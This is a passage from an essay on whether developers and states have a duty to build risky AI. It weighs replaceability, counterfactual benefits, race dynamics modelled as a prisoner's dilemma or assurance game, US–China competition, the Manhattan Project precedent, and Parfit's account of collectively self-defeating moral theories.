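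This change of mind matters for AI because few developers can be certain what their rivals will do. Suppose two laboratories could each build a system that would do 100 units of harm, and the harm is the same whether one builds or both do. If refusing has no drawback, even a slight chance that the other laboratory will also refuse is reason enough to refuse. Now suppose that refusing alone adds 5 units of harm, because the laboratory that builds is the less careful one. If *p* is the chance that the other refuses, refusing has the better expected result when 100*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 5%. A laboratory that was 90% sure its rival would build should still refuse. If refusing alone added 50 units of harm, *p* would have to be more than a third.

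Judging the argument that "they will probably build it anyway" requires estimating how probable that is and how much worse the outcome would be if only the rival built it. The effect of refusing also depends on who refuses. An engineer who resigns may change very little, a company that withdraws may change more, and a government that stops every company in its territory changes more still. If all the world's developers decide together, no one is left to replace them, so they can't excuse the harm by saying that it would have happened anyway, though they can take credit for the whole benefit.

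### How complete replacement is

People who want to do good with their careers face the same question about benefits. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charities have many applicants, and the runner-up might save nine, so Sophie would save only one more life a week by taking the job. MacAskill concludes that she would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving much of the money away, because whoever would otherwise have that job would probably donate very little.

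The better-paid job might be one that many people consider harmful, such as engineering for an oil company. MacAskill argues that harm need not rule it out in two kinds of case:

- The job makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. The oil company would hire another engineer, who would cause at least as much pollution, and the people whom climate change harms might even gain from Sophie's donations.
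- The job changes who suffers, but the harm is an unintended side effect. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different poor people from those a replacement would have hurt. This can be acceptable if the trader does less harm overall, or if the benefits are much greater than the harm. Saving 101 people would not justify causing the deaths of 100 others.

MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately made the factories less efficient than another manager would have, and he used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the defense to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

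An extinction risk from AGI, like the oil company's emissions, affects everyone. If a careful laboratory lowered the total risk, it would leave nobody with worse prospects, so MacAskill's first condition would hold. But if its entry made rivals hurry, everyone could be worse off. An autonomous weapon is more like the wheat trade, because a change in who or what selects the targets may change which civilians die. MacAskill says explicitly that he is ranking careers by how much good they do, not asking what anyone is obliged to do, so even a successful defense of this kind would not establish a duty.

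In 2015, 80,000 Hours, the careers advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, retreated from replaceability as a rule of thumb. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the charity apologized for having sometimes implied that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero, and for using that idea as a partial defense of harmful work. It gave several reasons for thinking that replacement is incomplete. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, and the next one may be much worse. A runner-up who does not get the job will do something else, which has its own effects.

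Suppose a surgeon would save 100 people, and there is an 80% chance that the hospital could find a replacement, who would save 90. Without the surgeon, the expected number of lives saved is 0.8 × 90, or 72, so the surgeon's impact is 28 lives. The chance of being replaced reduces the surgeon's impact without eliminating it, and the same applies to harm. As 80,000 Hours put it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

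Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, thinks that technical workers are especially hard to replace. Few people have the right training, and a new team may struggle to understand what the old one built. Even when an employer finds a replacement, the delay can be long enough that a weapon is no longer needed or new managers cancel the project. Chiodo advises students to change "someone else will" to "someone else *might*". He also suggests that colleagues agree in advance on what they will refuse to build, so that one is less likely to step in for another.

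Evidence that a team would be hard to replace strengthens the case for building or the case against it, depending on what the team is making. If handing over the work would be difficult and cause a long delay, that is a reason to refuse when the work is harmful and to stay when it saves lives.

### Counting a benefit that arrives early

Suppose an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year. One company could have it ready in year 8. If that company declines, another will deliver an equally good system in year 10. By year 30, the first company's system would have saved 2.2 million lives over 22 years, and the second company's would have saved 2 million over 20 years. The first company's decision to build therefore saves only the difference, 200,000 lives. Counting to year 100 doesn't change this difference, because both totals grow by the same amount.

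The credit depends heavily on what would happen otherwise:

| If the company declines | Lives credited to building by year 8 |
|---|---|
| Someone else delivers in year 8 | 0 |
| Someone else delivers in year 10 | 200,000 |
| Equal chances of year 10 and year 20 | 700,000 |
| Nobody delivers before year 30 | 2.2 million by year 30 |

If the two cases are equally likely, the company gains two years in one and twelve in the other, an average of seven. A small chance that nobody else will build for a long time can therefore contribute much of the expected benefit. The benefit also depends on the quality of the system. If the company's version saved 110,000 people a year and the rival's version took until year 15 to catch up, the company would be credited with saving 220,000 lives over the first two years and another 50,000 over the next five.

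One also has to subtract the good the company could have done instead. If the same money and staff would have saved 150,000 people through vaccination, building the system in year 8 saves only 50,000 more people, not 200,000. Glover makes the same point about the weapons scientist's other research.

Harms should be counted the same way. If the system also killed 20,000 patients a year through errors, and the rival's version would kill just as many, then building two years earlier adds 40,000 deaths. The benefit is still five times the harm, as it would be if nobody else were building. When the yearly benefits and harms are constant, the rival's later version reduces the difference that building makes to each by the same proportion.

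A catastrophe that could happen only once works differently. Suppose each system carries the same small chance of killing everyone when first switched on, and the rival's system would be switched on only if the company declined. Building early then adds no extra chance of catastrophe, though any catastrophe would come two years sooner. But if the two years would have gone into safety research, building early might raise the chance. With eight billion people alive, an extra probability of 1 in 40,000 means 200,000 expected deaths, enough to cancel the whole benefit of getting the cures two years sooner. If the company's greater care instead lowered the chance by the same amount, it would save as many expected lives as the earlier cures.

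### If someone will build it anyway

If someone else will build the technology anyway, the objection that this company would be creating a new danger is weaker. But the people the technology would save will be saved anyway too. If the rival's system would be just as good, just as safe and just as early, the company's decision to build makes no difference. Building may then be permissible, but premise 3 is false and there is no duty to build.

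An advocate can't consistently say both that a company must build risky AI because millions will otherwise die and that it needn't worry about the danger because a rival will build the same thing. If a rival will build it anyway, those people won't die for lack of this company's system. Otherwise, the company would be responsible for the danger as well as the cure. Andreessen's claim that any slowdown leads to deaths also overlooks what other companies would do. A slowdown by one company causes deaths only to the extent that others don't make up for it, while a slowdown by every company could cause far more deaths but would also postpone or prevent far more harm.

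In his essay, Amodei avoids the contradiction by arguing that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. This is consistent, but the two outcomes rest on different assumptions about what happens if one actor refuses. If nobody else would build AI, both the benefits and the risk of catastrophe count in full. If an authoritarian state would build it, most of the medical benefits may arrive anyway, and the argument depends on how much worse it would be for that state to build AI. Someone unsure which would happen can weigh each scenario by its probability, but can't take the benefits from one and the risks from the other.

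If a rival will build the AI anyway, a consequentialist gives less weight to the good and the harm of building it, in the same way for both. But 80,000 Hours points out that, on most non-consequentialist views, it is wrong to shoot someone a hit man is about to shoot, even though the victim would die either way. There is no matching duty to give someone medicine that another doctor is about to give them. On these views, showing that a rival will build anyway removes the duty to build but may leave part of the objection to building. MacAskill's conditions limit how much of the objection remains, because an act that leaves nobody worse off is much easier to defend than shooting the victim.

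### Which arguments survive

A duty-to-build argument can still work when nobody else would do the job, as with the clinics that leave tomosynthesis switched off. The actor can then claim credit for nearly all the benefit, but it is also responsible for nearly all the harm, because no competitor would have caused that harm anyway.

Arguments from speed also still apply, but they support a smaller benefit. In the example above, someone who argues that the company must build has to defend a benefit of 200,000 lives, then weigh it against the cost of building, the other uses of the money, and any added danger from moving faster. The two years gained may be well worth it. But a disease's estimated annual death toll can't establish the duty alone, because it doesn't show how many years one particular company would save.

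The remaining possibility is that this actor would build something better or safer than its replacement would. The older chemist makes this argument to George, and it is stronger if the weapons program is inevitable, because George can hold the program back by joining only if it would go on without him. For AGI, the argument requires that a careful developer's entry displace a more careless one, or at least make the others safer. If the careless laboratory carries on at the same speed beside the careful one, the world has two dangerous projects instead of one. A laboratory that relies on this argument needs evidence about what its rivals do after it enters, as well as evidence that its own work is safer than theirs.

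## Race assumptions: whether rivals will build anyway and whether racing helps

Predictions about what rivals will do usually rest on the race assumption, which combines four separate claims:

- Rivals are trying to build the capability, or soon will be.
- They will carry on whatever this actor does.
- Being first is decisive.
- Hurrying does not ruin the prize, for example by producing a system that nobody can control.

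A duty to build *quickly* depends on four assumptions. The first is that rivals are trying to build risky AI too; if they are not, this actor can take its time. The second is that they would continue if it stopped; otherwise, its own haste creates the race. The third is that coming second is much worse than winning; otherwise, losing does little harm. The fourth is that haste would not make the system uncontrollable; if it did, the winner would gain nothing worth having.

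Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the view that a state, usually the United States, should try above all to reach AGI before its competitors. A state that took this view would reject rules that slow its own developers and try to slow developers in other countries. They discuss the view as a claim about national self-interest because the moral version is harder to defend. A country might gain from dominating the world even if everyone else lost. To show that the country has a moral duty to race, supporters must also show that its victory would be much better for the world than a rival's, perhaps because a democracy would be less likely to abuse such power.

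### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

People who favor racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both inform than if both keep quiet.

An assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but has a different solution. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The only reason for either hunter not to cooperate is doubt about whether the other will.

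Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that reflect the case for racing, then change them as their argument proceeds. The table gives the payoff to one of two actors. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
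| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this actor races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call "dominant". It gives 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. But if both actors race, they get 2 each, whereas they would get 3 each if both held back.

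The risks of a race, such as war or loss of control over AI, lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Neither side has a reason to stop, since 1 is still better than the 0 it would get by holding back while its rival races. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate everyone else then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. An actor now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

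This is correct in the strict sense, but racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so an actor even slightly unsure of its rival would do best to race. Only the gains from cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, turn the situation into an assurance game. With those gains, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 5*p* is greater than 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs are illustrative. But the case against racing evidently depends more on whether cooperation is possible and valuable than on whether the winner could dominate.

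If the rival is certain to race, racing has the higher payoff even in the final numbers, 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case, partly because human extinction may be much worse than letting a rival win. If extinction risk reduced the payoff to −1 when both race, it would be better to let the rival race alone. They also think the case is unrealistic, since no actor is certain to race and each can influence the other.

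That influence matters because the usual argument for racing treats the rival's choice as fixed. Suppose instead that the rival sees what this actor does before deciding, and holds back 90% of the time if this actor holds back but only 10% of the time if this actor races. With the original payoffs, holding back is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. If the percentages were 80 and 20, the two choices would be equally good. So an actor can face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and still do better by holding back, as long as its rival responds strongly enough.

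### Whether being first is decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how some people expect AI to provide one. In their view, AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research, so whoever has the best systems will improve them fastest and a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use these systems to design and manufacture new weapons, such as huge drone swarms, cyberweapons that stop an enemy from retaliating, and defenses that can shoot down nuclear missiles. With these weapons, the leader can disarm its opponents with few losses of its own and shut down their AI programs.

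Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay widely read in Washington. He wrote that if AI rapidly improved itself, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In his view, the winner could overcome even a nuclear-armed opponent, so if China won, the free world might not survive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. In that case being first is not enough, and the winner needs a long lead. They give several reasons why a long lead would be hard to get:

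- Catching up is usually easier than moving the frontier forward. A follower can, for instance, train its own model on the outputs of the leader's.
- Spies may steal the model. On a security scale whose fifth and highest level would stop the best-resourced states, AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3.
- A country that expects to lose can sabotage the leader's data centers or fire missiles at them.

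The risk of theft is a particular problem for the case for racing. If a country builds quickly without protecting its models, its rival may steal them and have them too.

Experience so far suggests that leads are short-lived. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that a temporary gain in speed does not justify giving up safety rules. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

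Past gaps are weaker evidence if AI comes to do most AI research, because the leader might then improve faster than anyone could copy it. This is less speculative than when Aschenbrenner wrote. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this shift may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Even so, a country has a decisive advantage only if it can control its own AI. Very rapid progress makes that harder, and might produce a system that could dominate the world but that no government controls.

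In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief in a decisive advantage also counts against racing. If superintelligence would let one state overpower the others, and states care most about survival, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. The advantage that gives states a reason to hurry therefore also means that hurrying may start a war, and without that advantage there is less need to hurry.

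### What hurrying does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects precautions. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

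A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The simplest case has *n* teams that know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

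*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

with *s* limited to 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It improves when *µ* is larger, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by taking risks.

If *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
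| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same. Teams without this knowledge can't adjust in this way.

However, adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (*µ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

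The model also gives some support to Aschenbrenner, who argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead to improve safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 allows complete safety. But teams in the model get their lead from capability, which they do not choose. A country that got ahead by skipping precautions would already have given up the safety that its lead was meant to allow.

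Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that only the first matters, so their results cannot show that being first is decisive. Because they also give every team the same values, their model cannot show what would happen if one team were careful on principle, as companies that join the race for safety's sake say they are.

Supporters of racing also reply that slowing AI down could slow safety research, as well as postpone the benefits. Researchers learn how to control advanced AI partly by studying it, and may soon use AI to do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models to study safety before a better one replaces it. Competition also gives companies a reason to use their staff and computers to make AI more powerful rather than to study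 safety. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails.

They also point out that a technical solution would remove only one of the dangers. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still help a dictator take over the world, or frighten a rival state into starting a war. Rapid change could make societies collapse, and people could gradually hand so much authority to AI systems that they lost control of their own institutions. Preventing these outcomes requires laws and treaties, which take time. So even if safety research needs powerful AI, that is a reason to build it eventually, not necessarily to build it first.

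Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so neither paper is independent support for the other. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a preventive war is far from certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which makes attacking either extremely dangerous. They are more worried about a crisis in which AI leaves leaders little time to decide and neither side knows how strong the other is. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race could also make the dispute over the island more dangerous.

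Rendall and colleagues mainly object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care about those rules itself, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

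Leaders are most likely to knowingly build something unsafe when they believe that being first is decisive. Another commentary from the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology could destroy them, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often say a race is under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI policy "Winning the Race", and Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the policy treats AI as a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor".

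But officials mean different things by winning. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the Biden administration wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, and tried to do so by restricting its supply of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. For David Sacks, then the White House's leading official on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a competition for customers, which has no set end, and coming second in it can still be very valuable.

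Chip policy reflects this disagreement. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

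Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence began largely as fiction. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Amadori and colleagues, he thinks American companies have used the story to attract resources and justify lighter regulation.

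Transformer gives examples of people invoking competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". All of these people had something to gain, though this doesn't show that they were wrong about China.

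Chinese policy is more direct evidence of whether rivals will build anyway. American fears began in 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI, but says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.

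Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government has also not centralized the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state's plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies spend much less than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese firms, but Transformer reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees a broader difference. In his view,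 American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centers to create AGI, while Chinese developers concentrate on making AI efficient and getting it into use.

China has stayed close behind the United States in AI despite spending less. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. This is good evidence that Chinese companies will keep building capable AI, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

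Much of the case that China isn't racing comes from a small group of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the essay in The Wire China, the Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite him repeatedly. Public documents also reveal little about secret programs. Still, a project on the scale of the American data centers would be hard to hide, and nobody in this debate has produced evidence of one.

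Aschenbrenner's argument does not require China to be racing already. He thought China would be a formidable competitor "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes". If he is right, an American government that waited for proof that China was racing might lose its lead. He also hoped that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China agreed not to build its own superintelligence. This is the best reason to stay ahead even though China's government has shown no sign of racing.

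American policy affects whether the forecast that China will build anyway comes true. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. China has been setting up its own AI safety institutions, and in spring 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI. The argument for a duty to race requires that China will go on at the same speed whatever the United States does, and this evidence makes that difficult to claim, though it doesn't show that China would stop if the United States did.

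### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which the commission took as its model in 2024, began with fear of a rival. German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The fear was reasonable. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and its army soon started a uranium research program.

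By 1942, however, German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The Allies did not know this, and for more than two years they justified their own project by a race that was largely one-sided. In November 1944, Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

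Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main weapons laboratory, early in 1944. He hated the idea of building an atomic bomb, but believed that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. In March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb effort, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of December.

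Hardly anyone followed Joseph Rotblat in leaving the Manhattan Project. He wrote in 1985 that many of his colleagues were curious whether the bomb would work, and that others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. He said some had doubts but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the bomb in July and used it to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

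None of this shows that the Allies were wrong to begin. They could act only on what they knew in 1941, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been terrible enough to justify building the bomb even if the probability of one was modest. But a duty to build because a rival is building lasts only while there is good reason to think the rival is building. After November 1944 the scientists needed a different justification, and most stayed without looking for one. The same limit applies to the argument that the United States must build AGI because of China, so anyone who makes it should be able to say what evidence about China would end the duty.

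The bomb's later history also casts doubt on whether being first is decisive, since the United States was the only nuclear power for four years but never came close to dominating the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the design from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence, Stalin greatly expanded his own program after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Allies had raced against Germany, which was barely competing, and in doing so had helped the Soviet Union build the weapon sooner. Rotblat even came to doubt his original reason for joining the project, because he thought that if Hitler had possessed a bomb in the last days of the war, Hitler would probably have ordered its use on London whatever the Allies threatened in return.

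## When the same argument binds the rival or supports a duty not to build

If two rivals each consider themselves the careful developer, both can conclude from the six premises that they have a duty to build. Someone else can agree about the stakes and conclude that neither may build, because AGI could cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent.

### Two states that each trust themselves

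Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland, that could each build AGI. Each thinks its own system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's a 20% chance. Each therefore expects to make the world safer by building.

Northland and Southland can't both be the more careful country. At least one government is mistaken, and if they are equally careful, both are. Suppose each system in fact has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only one country builds, the risk is 10%. If both build and neither stops the other from switching its system on, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, assuming the two systems fail independently. Each government thought it was replacing a 20% risk with a 5% one, but together they almost doubled the risk that either would have created alone.

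Both governments may still have been reasonable. Each can inspect its own laboratories but knows the other's mainly through spies and public statements. If the duty depends on all the facts, at most one of them had a duty to build as the more careful developer, though perhaps both did if it depends on what each could know. An American who takes the second view has to accept that Chinese officials with good grounds for trusting their own laboratories more are also right to build.

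A government's belief that it is more careful than its rival is weak evidence that it is. Suppose that a more careful government would believe this 95% of the time, and a less careful one 90% of the time. Starting from even odds, the belief raises the chance that the government is the more careful one from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The philosopher McMahan describes the same problem in war in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, writing that most people in most countries believe that any threat they face is unjust and any threat they pose is just. A government that wants to know whether it is the more careful one would learn more from things an outsider could check, such as whether it has ever cancelled a project because of a failed safety test.

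### What universalizability requires

Moral judgments are usually thought to be universalizable. *Impartiality and Consistency* (1961) explains that, on this view, anyone who says Jones ought to do something must also accept that Smith ought to do it in the same circumstances. "We must build because we are us" fails this test, but "We must build because we are a democracy and our rival plans to conquer its neighbors" passes as long as the speaker would accept the same duty for any other democracy in that position.

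Passing the test doesn't show much. Hare holds in *Freedom and reason* (1963) that universalizability is a thesis about the logic of moral judgments, and that nothing substantially moral follows from it. Someone can consistently think that every country that trusts itself should build AGI, even if the result would be terrible.

McMahan sets a harder test for preventive war, which is war against a threat that is not yet imminent. Any conditions said to permit such a war must have implications we can accept when everybody applies them. The Bush administration called its 2003 invasion of Iraq self-defense because Iraq, it said, had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought an aggressive war, and had made hostile statements about the United States. Critics replied that much the same was true of the United States. By those criteria, Iraq could have claimed a right to attack first, a right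 nobody in the administration would have conceded.

Some arguments for racing to AGI fail this harder test too. If the United States must build because China has capable laboratories and wants to lead the world in AI, then China must build because the United States has better laboratories and a policy called "Winning the Race". An argument that only one of them has a duty to build must rest on a relevant difference between them.

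### When everyone does their duty and the result is worse

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains how a moral theory can fail by its own standards even when everyone follows it correctly. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if no one had. In one case, two parents who can't communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own child from the lesser harm, both children suffer the greater one. Neither parent has made a mistake, since each did what was better for their own child whatever the other did.

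Such cases can arise when a theory gives different people different aims, when each person's success depends partly on what others do, and when nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Parfit notes that most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and that this can leave all their citizens worse off. A duty to build AGI to keep *our* country safe can have this result, because Americans and Chinese may both be in more danger if both governments build it. But Parfit doubted that the US–Soviet arms race fully met the last condition, because each side could see which weapons the other had deployed and respond.

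Parfit argues that a moral theory can't be directly self-defeating if it gives everyone the same aim, such as preventing a global catastrophe. He reasons that if people together produce the best possible outcome, each of them must have done what the theory required. In Northland and Southland, the trouble came from the governments' false estimates, not from their shared aim. This defends the theory but is little help to a government that can rely only on its own estimates.

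Sharing an aim also doesn't guarantee the best result. In an assurance game, the best outcome is that neither country builds, but each is safer building if the other does. Parfit objects that a theory is indeterminate in cases like this, since both countries could follow it perfectly and still end up building.

Parfit proposes revising theories that tell people to favor their own children or fellow citizens. Under his revision, when giving this priority would be self-defeating, each person ought to stop giving it if they believe that enough others will do the same. "Enough" means the smallest number who could make themselves, or the people they represent, better off by acting together than if everyone had kept to the old priority. Imagine that ten countries are developing AI, and that each country that pauses lowers its own citizens' well-being by 5 units but, by making everyone safer, raises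 the well-being of each of the ten countries' citizens by 1 unit. If six pause, each of the six gains 6 units and loses 5, so six is enough. A government that expects five others to pause ought to join them, even though its own citizens would gain 5 units instead of 1 if it did not. It would have no such duty if it expected only two others to pause.

Many people who build AI hold a similar conditional view. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone.

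Philosophers disagree about how damaging collective self-defeat is. Parfit thinks it counts heavily against a moral theory, since the theory's own aims are supposed to matter. Budolfson (2024) disputes this in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, and argues that morality itself is sometimes self-defeating. If Budolfson is right, a duty to build could be genuine even though everyone would be better off if nobody acted on it.

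### Opposite duties from equal stakes

Even for a developer with no rivals, the same kind of argument can support a duty not to build. An advocate says that we must build AGI if there is even a small chance that it will prevent human extinction, for example by stopping an engineered plague. A critic answers that, by the same reasoning, we must not build it if there is even a small chance that it will cause extinction, for example by designing the plague.

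Let *p* be the chance that building prevents the extinction of eight billion people, and *q* the chance that it causes it. Counting only people now alive, building saves an expected (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion lives. If both chances are 1%, the arguments for and against building cancel out, however much is at stake. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 1.01%, the expected result of building is a net loss of 800,000 lives. Because the stakes are so high, whether the calculation favors building depends on a difference much smaller than anyone can measure.

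Pascal's wager has the same weakness. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that because heaven is infinitely good, it is rational to believe in God as long as there is any chance that God exists. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, describes another reply, in which the unbeliever imagines a god who saves only skeptics. If there is any chance that this god exists, unbelief also offers an infinite expected reward.

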